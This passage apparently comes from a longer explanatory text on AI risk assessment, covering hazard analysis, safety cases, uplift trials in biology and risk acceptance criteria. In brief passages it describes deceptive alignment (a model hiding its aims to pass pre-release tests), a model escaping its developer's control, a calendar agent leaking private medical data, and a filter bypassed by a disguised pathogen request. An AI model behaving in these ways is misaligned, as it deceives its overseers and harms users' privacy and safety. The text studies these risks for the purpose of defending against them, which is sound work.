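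Doshi and colleagues adapted STPA to an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The agent has tools to list events, change them and send emails. In their example, a user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues. Nobody attacked the system and no tool malfunctioned, and a list of dangerous capabilities would be unlikely to include sending emails.

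Doshi and colleagues derived two requirements from losses such as this breach of privacy. Notification emails must leave out private information unless the user authorises it, and the agent must promptly tell every attendee about a change. They then turned each requirement into a rule that a program outside the agent could enforce. The first rule forbids calls to the email tool that contain data private from the recipient. The second requires each change to an event to lead directly to one email per attendee. They tested the rules on a simplified mathematical model of the system, using an automated search through possible sequences of actions. The search quickly found leaks when there were no rules. It found none with the rules in force, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the program that would enforce the rules on a real agent, and labelling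 every piece of data as private or public would take a lot of work.

FMEA works less well for the model itself. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives an illustrative entry for the model's alignment mechanism, the training meant to give it acceptable aims. The entry lists the failure mode as "Deceptive alignment occurs", meaning that the model only appears to have those aims, and the chance of detecting it as extremely low. This is a reasonable warning, but it puts the hardest part of the problem into one cell of a table. Thomas had complained of the same habit in fault trees, where engineers put all of a program's faults into a box labelled "software failure" and analyse them no further.

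*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) applies FMEA to a wider range of failures. Many are more tractable, such as tools that time out, interfaces that change, and unclear rules about whom to alert. An engineer can name a cause, a warning sign and a control for each of these, which suggests that FMEA is more useful for the systems around a model than for the model itself.

### Controls over the whole life of a system

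Most of the requirements in the coding-agent example concern what happens after the retailer starts using the model. Others could apply much earlier, when the developer chooses the training data. Feakins and colleagues criticise AI developers and safety researchers for neglecting both stages. They think these groups mostly use safety cases to argue that a system is safe to release because tests at the time of release found nothing wrong.

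Aircraft makers also test their products, for instance to see what a bird strike does to a propeller. But they consider an aircraft safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and testing is only one step. Feakins and colleagues want safety cases for AI to run from the start of development until the developer retires the system, and to cover the training data, training methods, the way the organisation works, safeguards and monitoring after release. They also find gaps in the reasoning of existing examples. One published template supports the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack directly with evidence, but includes no argument for why that evidence is enough.

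They sketch an alternative whose main claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. It divides this claim between two hazardous events, the weapons capabilities mentioned earlier and deceptive alignment. For each, it covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, with a place for evidence under each control. Deceptive alignment illustrates their complaint well, because a model that hides its aims would be expected to behave well in a test before release.

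The sketch is more an outline than an assessment. Its evidence comes from published research on various models and methods, not from one system. Feakins and colleagues took the two events from earlier sketches by AI safety researchers, not from a hazard analysis, and they admit that it is unclear which events developers should be looking for.

The comparison with aircraft is also limited because developers can't explain a model's behaviour from its design the way an engineer can explain why a wing will hold. As Touzet and colleagues point out, a model's internal workings come from training and nobody designed them part by part. Careful decisions during development therefore give weaker assurance than they do for an aircraft, and the argument for safety has to rely more on tests. This is a reason to test throughout training and use, which is close to what Feakins and colleagues recommend.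 OpenAI's pause over Astra, for example, followed tests on a model still in development.

### A model with no fixed use

The coding-agent analysis was possible because the retailer knew what the agent was for and what it could access. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, and its developer can't foresee most of the settings in which people will use it. Ziosi and colleagues list how to draw boundaries as an open problem. Companies retrain models and build them into other products, which makes it harder to distinguish producers from users, and there is no standard way to record who depends on what. Doshi and colleagues accept that this limits their own method, which they restricted to agents with one task because it is hard to state precise safety requirements for an agent with a wide scope. Khlaaf and Myers West are more critical and describe a "seeming inability to clearly specify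 the precise intended application of AI systems".

The objection to STPA is weaker than it first appears, because the analyst chooses the system boundary. The *STPA Handbook* recommends including the parts of the system over which its designers have some control. The retailer's deployment has a natural boundary even if the model itself does not.

The same is true when a developer uses its own model internally, the case Mylius analysed. Anthropic's hacking exercises were also deployments in this sense, with a known task, a limited set of machines and one outside contractor. An analyst reviewing the controls might well have considered what would happen if the model were told the internet connection was closed when it was open, though this is easier to see in hindsight.

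A public chat service is harder to analyse. It has countless uses, but the developer has only a few control actions: answering or refusing a request, sending it to a reviewer, suspending an account or withdrawing the model. Touzet and colleagues outline such an analysis. In their example, an automated filter lets through a disguised request for a laboratory protocol, human intervention comes too late, and a malicious user gets instructions for making a new pathogen. An analyst could use this example to set requirements for the filter and for the speed of human review. But whether an answer is dangerous often depends on the intentions of the person asking, which the developer usually can't see, so the analyst can't list the dangerous circumstances as completely as for an aircraft's brakes. If the developer publishes the weights, its last effective control action is the decision to publish.

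Analysing each deployment also comes too late for some decisions, because a developer has to decide whether to release a model before most of its deployments exist. The developer could analyse a few typical deployments and publish the conditions it assumed, such as a permission gate and working backups, but it would have little assurance that customers met them. Customers would also have to revisit their analyses for each new version of the model. They could keep the losses and most of the control structure, but would need to recheck anything that depended on the old model's abilities.

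Finally, deployments are not independent, because they share a model. Thomas recalls that engineers on the space shuttle Challenger believed its primary and backup seals were independent, when cold weather could affect both. Similarly, a flaw in a widely used model could appear in thousands of companies at once, even if each had correctly judged its own risk to be small. Their separate analyses would not cover the combined risk, so someone who can see all the deployments would have to analyze it. For a model that runs on the developer's computers, the developer is the obvious candidate.

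## What a capability score leaves out of a risk estimate

A hazard analysis shows how a system could cause harm. Someone who has to weigh the combined risk of a model, across everybody who uses it, also needs a rough idea of how much harm to expect. For deliberate misuse, a simple estimate multiplies four quantities:

*expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success*

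Attackers are the people who want to cause the harm in question, whether or not they ever try. Attempts per attacker is a yearly average, so it can be well below one.

A capability test mainly helps estimate the chance that an attack succeeds. An uplift trial measures this fairly directly, but with a question set, someone still has to guess how often correct answers lead to successful attacks. Some tests also help estimate the damage per success. Estimates of the first two factors have to come from police records, past incidents and intelligence work, and there is little such information about rare attacks. Formal risk models split each factor into smaller steps, but they require the same information.

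### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that 2,000 people want to commit a certain kind of fraud against companies, and 10% of them try once each year. Without a model, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $5 million. That comes to 200 attempts, two successes and $10 million in losses a year. The developer of a new model runs an uplift trial and finds that people who use the model succeed 3% of the time.

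If all the fraudsters have access to the model, they succeed six times a year and take $30 million. The added $20 million is the model's *marginal risk*, the difference between the risk with the model and the risk without it. If only 5% have access, they use the model in about 10 of the 200 attempts, which adds 0.2 successes a year on average, or $1 million. The marginal risk is 20 times larger in the first case, even though the trial result is the same in both. It also changes with who uses the model and how many people try.

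| Assumption | Added loss per year |
|---|---|
| Everyone has access | $20 million |
| 5% have access and try as often as the rest | $1 million |
| 5% have access and make half of all attempts | $10 million |
| Everyone has access, and twice as many people try because the fraud looks easier | $50 million |

Multiplying averages can give a badly wrong risk estimate, because the most active fraudsters would probably try hardest to get the model. An uplift trial also can't detect a rise in the number of attempts, since the experimenters recruit the participants and assign the task.

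How the developer expresses the uplift also matters. A rise from 1% to 3% and a rise from 0.01% to 0.03% are both threefold, but if everyone had access, the smaller rise would add only $200,000 a year.

Developers can change access to a model's capabilities without changing the model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks.

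### Rare and very large losses

Expected loss is an average, so very different dangers can have the same expected loss. Suppose (again with invented figures) that another model adds a one in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that costs $20 billion. Its expected loss is also $20 million a year.

Companies could manage the fraud, because they would lose money most years, notice the trend, buy insurance and tighten their checks. The rare attack would cause no loss in 99% of decades, but when it happened it would cost a thousand times as much as a year of the added fraud. An insurer that can pay $20 million every year may go bankrupt if it has to pay $20 billion at once. If the harm is deaths, years without an attack do not offset them.

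The estimate for the rare attack is also much harder to correct. A few years of fraud records would be enough to reveal a bad guess about the success rate. But if the rare attack had a one in 100 chance of happening each year, making the expected annual loss $200 million, there would still be about a 90% chance of a decade without one. Ten years without an attack would therefore hardly help distinguish that chance from one in 10,000.

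An assessor should therefore give the average loss and the probability that losses exceed each of several sizes. These probabilities matter a great deal for frontier safety frameworks, which mostly concern very large harms.

### What biology benchmarks miss

A score may be a poor guide even to the chance of success, the factor that tests do address. The best evidence comes from biology, because researchers there have tested models of roughly the same generation on question sets, on longer computer tasks and in a laboratory.

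*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, reviewed the published biological tests of eight AI companies. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models had approached or passed expert scores on most of the public sets, so companies could no longer use those sets to rule out dangerous capabilities.

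The sets also vary in how closely they resemble the work of making a pathogen. Ho and Berg thought most highly of the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virology laboratories and on which expert virologists average 22.1% in their own specialties. In another common test, the model has to spot errors that the test's makers inserted into a published laboratory protocol, but a real attacker could look up the correct protocol.

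Ho and Berg were most concerned about two omissions. Neither written questions nor text-based uplift trials, such as the one Anthropic ran for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, test the manual skill people acquire by practising at the bench. The tests also provide little evidence about whether an attacker could get a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to do unnoticed. Ho and Berg did not think these omissions proved the sceptics right, because many people already have laboratory access and expert virologists don't seem to rank manual skill above the other obstacles.

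They concluded that a low score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is highly ambiguous. They did not think the tests gave strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but they thought Anthropic was largely right to strengthen its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule this out. In terms of the equation, a high score removes a reason to think the chance of success is low, but gives little idea of what that chance is.

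Test designers have since found harder questions. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative but that a set of difficult ones still separates stronger models from weaker ones. It also found that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that may matter for real-world risks. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, partly because tests built on figures from scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work. Both efforts should help people rank models, but a ranking still doesn't give the probability of success.

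### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

An uplift trial in a real laboratory comes much closer to measuring the chance of success. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest so far. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people, mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience, worked on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells.

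The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants got an equipped laboratory and safety training but no protocols and no help from people, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

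The main measure was completion of three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Almost nobody managed all three.

| Measure | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (just short of significance) |
| A typical task, estimated from all five | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

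The interval is the range of ratios that fit the data reasonably well. For the main measure, it runs from models cutting success by three quarters to models more than doubling it. In the fraud example, where the loss without a model is $10 million a year, the marginal risk would lie anywhere between a saving of $7.6 million and an added loss of $16.2 million.

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher completion rates, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so the lack of a significant difference does not show that the models had no effect. Their post hoc estimate for a typical task gives about an 85% probability that the models helped at least somewhat, and suggests that the average uplift was probably below 2.6 times.

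Other results also suggested modest help. Participants with models grew their cells about six days sooner. A larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, which might matter if an attacker had longer than eight weeks. But both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

The trial also covered only the middle stages of an attack. The researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, and participants did the tasks separately, without having to combine them into one project. The trial's success rate is therefore the chance that someone who already has a laboratory can complete part of the work.

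### The same generation of models on a screen

Results on computer tasks were very different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Many of the models were the same as in the laboratory trial. Novices who used them were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores.

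That ratio is well above the top of the ranges that Hong and colleagues found. Treating it as the increase in an attacker's chance of success would give a much larger marginal risk than the laboratory results support. The studies used different people and tasks, so the gap has no single cause, but manual work is an obvious candidate. Trained scientists seem to have a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but that it helps less in the laboratory.

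A capability score can also understate how well a model performs in practice. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot that assembles DNA. All three physical runs worked, a higher success rate than in simulation. This is probably because researchers in the physical runs kept returning error messages to the model until its program ran, whereas in the simulated tests the model did not always check its own work. Three runs is a very small sample, and skilled people carried them out. Still, a robot does some of the manual work that novices find hard, so that work may not remain a barrier for them.

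### Newer models and more skilled users

People who worry about biological misuse can reply that the laboratory trial's null result applies only to the participants and models tested, and doesn't show how much newer models or more skilled users could do. Hong and colleagues agree, and warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

The best evidence for this reply comes from the trial's own records. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes a reanalysis by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio of the DNA assembly task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces from a bank of 17. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials had asked for the correct pieces, but only 12 finished the task, so lack of manual skill seemed to be the problem.

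Many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, including the correct ones. According to their notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong assembly method. Of the remaining 29, whose plans could have worked, 12 (41%) succeeded. The models had often given wrong advice on this step. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

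This makes it quite likely that a repeat of the trial would find a larger uplift, but it doesn't measure that uplift. The 29 may also have been more careful workers than the rest, in which case better advice would help the others less than the 41% suggests.

The evidence on user skill is more mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outperformed the novices who used them, so people could have gotten more out of the same models. But in the laboratory trial, participants who used the models more were not clearly better at growing cells, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image.

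Anthropic gave biologists with PhD-level training 16 hours to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA, in a trial reported in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the 10 who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than a control group of six who had only the internet. But nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best one had two critical failures.

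Here the score improves without an obvious change in the chance of success. A protocol with four fatal errors, if followed exactly, fails just as surely as one with six. A skilled biologist might notice and fix some of the errors in the lab, and four would presumably be easier to fix than six, but a written test can't measure how often this would happen. Anthropic itself said that how much real-world risk follows from measured uplift depends on factors that are hard to quantify, including laboratory skill and access to materials.

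More skilled attackers also change several terms of the equation, because they are fewer and start with a higher chance of success. In a hypothetical case, a model that raised an expert's chance from 20% to 30% would multiply it by only 1.5 but add one success for every ten attempts. A model that raised a novice's chance from 0.1% to 0.5% would multiply it by five but add one success for every 250 attempts.

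The reply is sound but easy to take too far. It would apply to any reassuring trial, since a better model or a cleverer user can always come along, and it gives no reason by itself to think the uplift is large. Trials can also overstate the danger, as Ho and Berg point out, if the stand-in task is too easy or the experimenters provide a laboratory that a real attacker would struggle to get.

It seems reasonable to treat each trial as an estimate for the date it was run, and to repeat it. METR (2026), in a post by one of the people who ran the laboratory trial, proposes running trials about twice a year and using the results to check the cheaper tests that developers run on each model. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million estimated for one of the leading biology benchmarks, but it took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it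 was running. The proposal also depends on developers being able to tighten a model's safeguards after release, which they can't do if they have published its weights.

### Measuring how far a model moves an attacker

Some of these problems come from testing a model's skill without specifying whose attack it would help. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published in 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, proposes instead measuring how far a model moves a particular actor towards a particular harm. In its analogy, a gate is the point at which the harm becomes feasible, and a ladder is whatever the actor can use to reach it, such as money, expertise, equipment and staff. A model can supply some of the rungs the actor lacks.

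A state with a civilian nuclear industry already has much of what it needs to build a nuclear weapon, so a model that helps with a few technical decisions could matter. The same model can explain uranium enrichment to an ordinary person, who still has no centrifuges or uranium. Severity needs its own estimate, because harms that are hard to cause are not always worse than harms that are easy to cause.

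CSIS lists six things that a test of dangerous capabilities should measure. The laboratory trial covers some of them well.

| What to measure | What the laboratory trial offers |
|---|---|
| The harmful outcome and the threshold for it | Production of a stand-in virus, with no release and no casualties |
| The actor, and what the actor already has | Novices with an equipped laboratory |
| The obstacle that the model removes or weakens | Some help with growing cells, little with assembling DNA |
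| The change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or expertise needed | Faster cell growth, no detectable rise in completion |
| The human help and physical constraints that remain | Participants got materials and a laboratory, so these went untested |
| Whether the capability also helps defenders | Not studied |

This is clearly better than a bare score, because testers must name a baseline and admit which steps they skipped. But it still doesn't produce a risk estimate, because testers could fill in every row without asking how many such actors exist or how often they try, which are the first two terms of the equation.

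How well a score predicts outcomes also depends on the field. Hacking takes place on computers, so testers can build an exercise that closely resembles a real attack, and a model may be able to carry out most of the steps without human help. CSIS cites the break-in at Hugging Face as an example. A high hacking score is therefore better evidence about the chance of success than a high biology score, but it is no better as evidence about how many attackers there would be or how much damage they would do.

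The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a survey in which forecasters said that if a future repeat of the trial with novices found a fivefold uplift, they would associate it with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The likelihood would rise fivefold if every outbreak depended on an attacker's chance of success and nothing else changed. A doubling would result if about a quarter of the likelihood came from attacks by people like the novices and the rest came from causes the model didn't affect, such as laboratory accidents. The forecasters may have reasoned quite differently, and their answer is a judgement about an event with very little history.

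## How much risk is acceptable, and who says so

To decide whether to release a model, a developer needs both an estimate of its risk and a *risk acceptance criterion*, a statement of how much risk is acceptable. In older industries, the criterion usually specifies a harm and its acceptable probability per unit, such as an hour of flight or a year of one person's life. AI developers' thresholds usually specify a capability or a harm, but no probability or unit.

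### Criteria in aviation, nuclear power and transport

American aviation has the best-known figure for acceptable risk, one in a billion per flight-hour. Ziosi and colleagues report that it comes from 1988 Federal Aviation Administration guidance and applies to failures that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing". The limit applies to each such failure separately, not to the aircraft as a whole.

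Aviation regulators used accident records to set their limit for catastrophic system failures. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and system faults caused roughly a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could bring it down, and they divided the allowance equally among them, which limits each to one per billion flight-hours. The 100 was a round guess, but it is on record, so an engineer who disagrees can argue for another number.

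The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses nuclear sites in Great Britain, uses pairs of upper and lower limits on risk. Its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft, sets the upper limit on any one person's risk of dying from a radiation accident at one in 10,000 a year and the lower limit at one in a million. A separate pair covers accidents at a site that would kill 100 or more people, immediately or eventually.

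| Field | Harm | Limit | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion | Flight-hour, for each type of failure |
| UK nuclear | Death of an individual in a radiation accident | Upper 1 in 10,000, lower 1 in 1 million | Person, per year |
| UK nuclear | An accident that kills 100 or more | Upper 1 in 100,000, lower 1 in 10 million | Site, per year |
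| French transport | Any | No worse overall than existing systems | Comparison |

ONR's first pair of nuclear limits covers the risk of death for a single person, although Ziosi and colleagues give the figures as risks per plant-year. If 10,000 people near a plant each faced an annual risk of one in 10,000, one of them would die each year on average, and the plant would still meet the limit for individuals. It would exceed a limit of one death per 10,000 plant-years by a factor of 10,000. ONR needs the second pair of limits because the first does not restrict how many people one accident can kill.

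ONR also sets frequency limits for finer steps of severity. Under the draft, a plant's upper limit for accidents that give somebody outside the site a small dose, between 0.1 and 1 millisievert, is once a year. For doses above 1,000 millisieverts, the limit is once in 10,000 years.

ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) describes these limits as guidance for its inspectors, except for some limits on radiation doses that are law. ONR regards risk above the upper limit as unacceptable and considers closing the plant. But it can let an old plant continue if the operator cannot reasonably reduce the risk quickly and has a plan to do so later. Shutting down some stores of nuclear material would not make them safer. Below the lower limit, inspectors check the operator's figures but do not press for improvements. The 2026 draft, which would replace ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles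 for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), renames this lower limit the "regulatory focus level" and warns inspectors not to treat it as a target.

At every level of risk, the law requires operators to make the risk *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP). They weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to reduce it, and they must act unless these are in "gross disproportion" to the benefit. ONR has no formula for gross disproportion, but for high risks it starts from a factor of ten, which comes from evidence to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. At that factor, if a new valve would avert harm worth £1 million, the operator would have to fit it unless it cost more than about £10 million.

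ALARP also explains why ONR calls the risks between its two limits "tolerable" rather than "acceptable". People put up with a tolerable risk for some benefit, provided someone controls it and reduces it further when possible.

An operator can often meet this duty without calculating a probability. It starts from "relevant good practice", meaning standards that ONR already recognises as satisfying the law, and must justify any departure from them. An AI regulator could impose a similar duty without anyone needing to know the probability of a catastrophe, for instance by requiring a developer to adopt any safeguard that comparable companies use unless the cost was grossly disproportionate. But the regulator would first need good practice worth copying, and ONR still asks for probability calculations when a plant is complex and its hazards are large.

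French transport regulators judge acceptable risk by comparison, which saves them from choosing a number. Their rule, *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good"), requires a new system such as a metro line to be no riskier than the existing ones. Because the comparison is overall, designers can accept more risk in one part if they reduce it elsewhere. The rule only works if there is an existing system that the public already accepts and whose safety record is known.

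### Starr on measuring risk and accepting it

Khlaaf and Myers West base their account of who should set such limits on Chauncey Starr, who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial nuclear power. Starr thought that experts should measure a risk and find ways to reduce it, and that society should decide whether to accept what remains. He thought a society that also leaves that decision to experts is behaving like an autocracy.

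Starr also distinguished individual from societal risk. In current usage, individual risk is one person's yearly probability of death, and societal risk is the probability of an event that kills many people. ONR's two pairs of limits follow this division. Starr was more concerned with how people value harm. Under an "individual" value system, each further day of disability for the same person counts for more than the last, so one person disabled for a year is a greater loss than 365 people disabled for a day each. Under the societal view, only the total number of days matters, so the two losses are equal. Starr associated autocracies and armed forces with the societal view, and thought that democracies use a mixture of the two.

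Khlaaf and Myers West conclude that AI developers have taken over a decision that belongs to the public. They also see American AI policy shifting towards the societal view, because its supporters justify risks to individuals by citing the need to stay ahead of China.

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, a commentary on Starr's work, mention two ways to find out what risks society accepts. One is to survey people, and the other is to analyse statistics on the risks they already take. Starr preferred statistics. *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* (Starr, 1981) set the upper bound for a nuclear plant at the level of the everyday risks that people normally accept, about one death per 10,000 people a year. But people may live with a risk because they have no choice. The statistical method would also be hard to apply to a new kind of AI harm, since nobody has lived with it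 yet.

The abstract of Starr's 1981 paper gives two inconsistent values for his lower figure, a target for designers: 10⁻⁸ deaths per person a year and "0.1 deaths/yr/million". The first equals 0.01 deaths per million people a year, not 0.1. Khlaaf and Myers West copied the mismatch, and so did *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The first value is probably correct, because Starr describes the target as about a hundredth of the minimal risk from natural hazards, and 10⁻⁸ fits if that risk is around one in a million a year. The two values differ tenfold, but the error doesn't affect Khlaaf and Myers West's argument.

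Starr proposed these numbers while working for the Electric Power Research Institute, the research body of the American electricity industry. According to the NRC history, his approach relied heavily on the industry's self-interest. A company that has paid for a reactor doesn't want to lose it, and Starr argued that this would often lead the company to make the reactor safer than the public demanded. The regulator would still have to set rules for anything that protects the public but not the plant, such as the containment building.

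An AI developer also has reasons to avoid a disaster that would ruin it. But if criminals misuse a model, most of the damage falls on other people and the model is unharmed. By Starr's reasoning, this is where a regulator is most needed. A company could set a criterion based on how much risk it can take without endangering its own survival, but this would protect the company more than the public. Ziosi and colleagues note that an international standard on risk techniques describes this method.

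The public has usually had a say in how much risk is acceptable without making the decision directly. In British and American nuclear regulation, officials wrote the numbers, but people outside the industry could challenge them first. HSE (1988), the British safety regulator's guidelines on tolerable nuclear risk, followed a recommendation from the Sizewell B inquiry. ONR traces its accident limits to arguments at public inquiries and to government policy statements. In the United States, an advisory committee began with trial numbers, and the NRC held two workshops and a public consultation before adopting safety goals in 1983.

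### What AI frameworks and laws specify

Most frontier safety frameworks use capability thresholds where a nuclear regulator would use a probability. Ziosi and colleagues argue that this makes safeguards harder to justify and calibrate, because they are no longer tied to a particular accident or harm.

How effective safeguards need to be depends on how much risk is acceptable. Suppose a developer estimates that a model without safeguards would create a one in 1,000 chance of a catastrophic attack each year. If the acceptable chance is one in 100,000, the safeguards have to stop 99% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. If it is one in 2,000, they only have to stop half. If every refusal stopped an attack, a refusal rate like Astra's 91.5% would be more than enough for the second limit but far too low for the first.

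Some frameworks define the harm they aim to prevent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. ONR's limit on accidents that kill 100 or more people also specifies a level of harm, but it includes a frequency, which OpenAI's definition lacks. Suppose two models could each contribute to an attack that kills 5,000 people, and the yearly chance of the attack is one in 100 for the first model and one in 10 million for the second. That averages 50 deaths a year for the first model and one death every 2,000 years for the second. Both models meet the definition, so OpenAI can't use it to decide which of them to release.

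A severity figure is useful for deciding which dangers a framework should cover, but whether a risk is acceptable depends on other wording. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Neither this standard nor ALARP sets a fixed number, but ALARP establishes what the two sides in a dispute should compare and puts the burden of proof on the operator, while OpenAI's wording leaves both unspecified.

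Other developers weigh risks against benefits, as Meta does in its framework and Anthropic in its risk reports. Ziosi and colleagues doubt that cost-benefit analysis suits decisions like these, because the uncertainty is high and many harms are hard to price.

California's SB 53, a frontier AI law signed in September 2025, also sets a severity threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

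These figures are much lower than OpenAI's, so an attack that killed 200 people could count under the law and fall outside OpenAI's definition. But the law refers to likelihood only in the phrase "foreseeable and material", which determines which risks it covers, not which ones a developer may accept. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes their thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities, how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and how they review this work before deploying a model. They don't have to state an acceptable probability.

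The European Union comes closer to asking for a criterion in the engineers' sense. Developers can sign its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code requires them to set "systemic risk acceptance criteria", where systemic risk means large-scale harm from the most capable models. For each such risk, the developer has to do the following:

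- define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached
- explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether that risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable
- justify why using them in this way keeps the risk acceptable
- leave a safety margin for uncertainty about the risk, the tests and the safeguards.

Developers can add other measures to the tiers, such as propensities or risk estimates. They can also replace the tiers with another kind of criterion if tiers don't suit the risk, except for the four risks that the Code singles out: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

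Capability tiers therefore satisfy the first requirement by design, but not the others. A developer that defines a tier as "can coach a novice through making a pathogen" would still have to explain why the risk is acceptable below that tier, or above it with certain safeguards. A convincing explanation needs some idea of how much risk is acceptable, and the Code leaves this to the developer. Under a separate measure, developers estimate probability and severity, but they may do so in words such as "unlikely" and "high". The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers, may in time make the standard more definite by rejecting weak justifications.

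Khlaaf and Myers West published their criticism a few months before the Code and SB 53 existed. Both require developers to reveal more of their reasoning, and the Code also requires them to defend it. Neither contains the publicly agreed level of risk that Khlaaf and Myers West found missing.

### Marginal risk and its baselines

Many developers judge a model by its marginal risk, which is a sensible way to work out what a release would change. If a criminal can already get the same help from a textbook, stopping a chatbot from giving it prevents very little harm. But the result depends heavily on the baseline, and Ziosi and colleagues found developers using several different baselines.

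| Baseline | How the total risk could still grow |
|---|---|
| An earlier state of the world, such as the tools of 2021 | It grows only by the amount the criterion allows, though the old baseline becomes harder to reconstruct |
| The developer's own previous model | Each model can be slightly riskier than the last |
| Competitors' models | Every developer can follow the least cautious one |
| A human expert | The model may be no more dangerous than one expert, but millions of people can consult it |

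If a developer accepts any model that adds no more than 10% to its predecessor's risk, the risk could reach 2.6 times the original level after ten releases and almost seven times after 20, even though every release passed. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. Measured against a fixed baseline, the tenth model would show an added risk of 160%. OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 uses a fixed baseline.

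Comparing each new system with the last lets risk build up only if the rule allows a small increase each time. The French transport rule makes the same comparison but allows no increase, so successive metro lines should become safer or stay equally safe. But that rule suits systems that replace each other. A new AI model often joins the existing ones, and attackers can then look for whichever has the weakest safeguards.

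Comparison with competitors can cause a different problem, even if nobody allows an increase. Suppose two developers each have an unreleased model that can help with a dangerous task, and each expects the other to release. Each can then argue, correctly given that expectation, that its own release adds almost no risk. Both release, and the total risk rises by the full amount even though each company calculated a marginal risk close to zero. SB 53 avoids part of this problem by excluding information only if it is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). This means a developer can't excuse its model's answers by pointing to another company's chatbot.

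Absolute limits can also let risk build up. The aviation limit is a rate per flight-hour, so it permits more accidents as people fly more. If a regulator allowed every AI developer a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, ten developers would together create a chance of about one in 100. Whoever sets a criterion for AI would have to specify whether it covers a model, a company or the whole industry. Ziosi and colleagues list the build-up of risk across the industry as an unsolved problem.

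### If no public body has set a number

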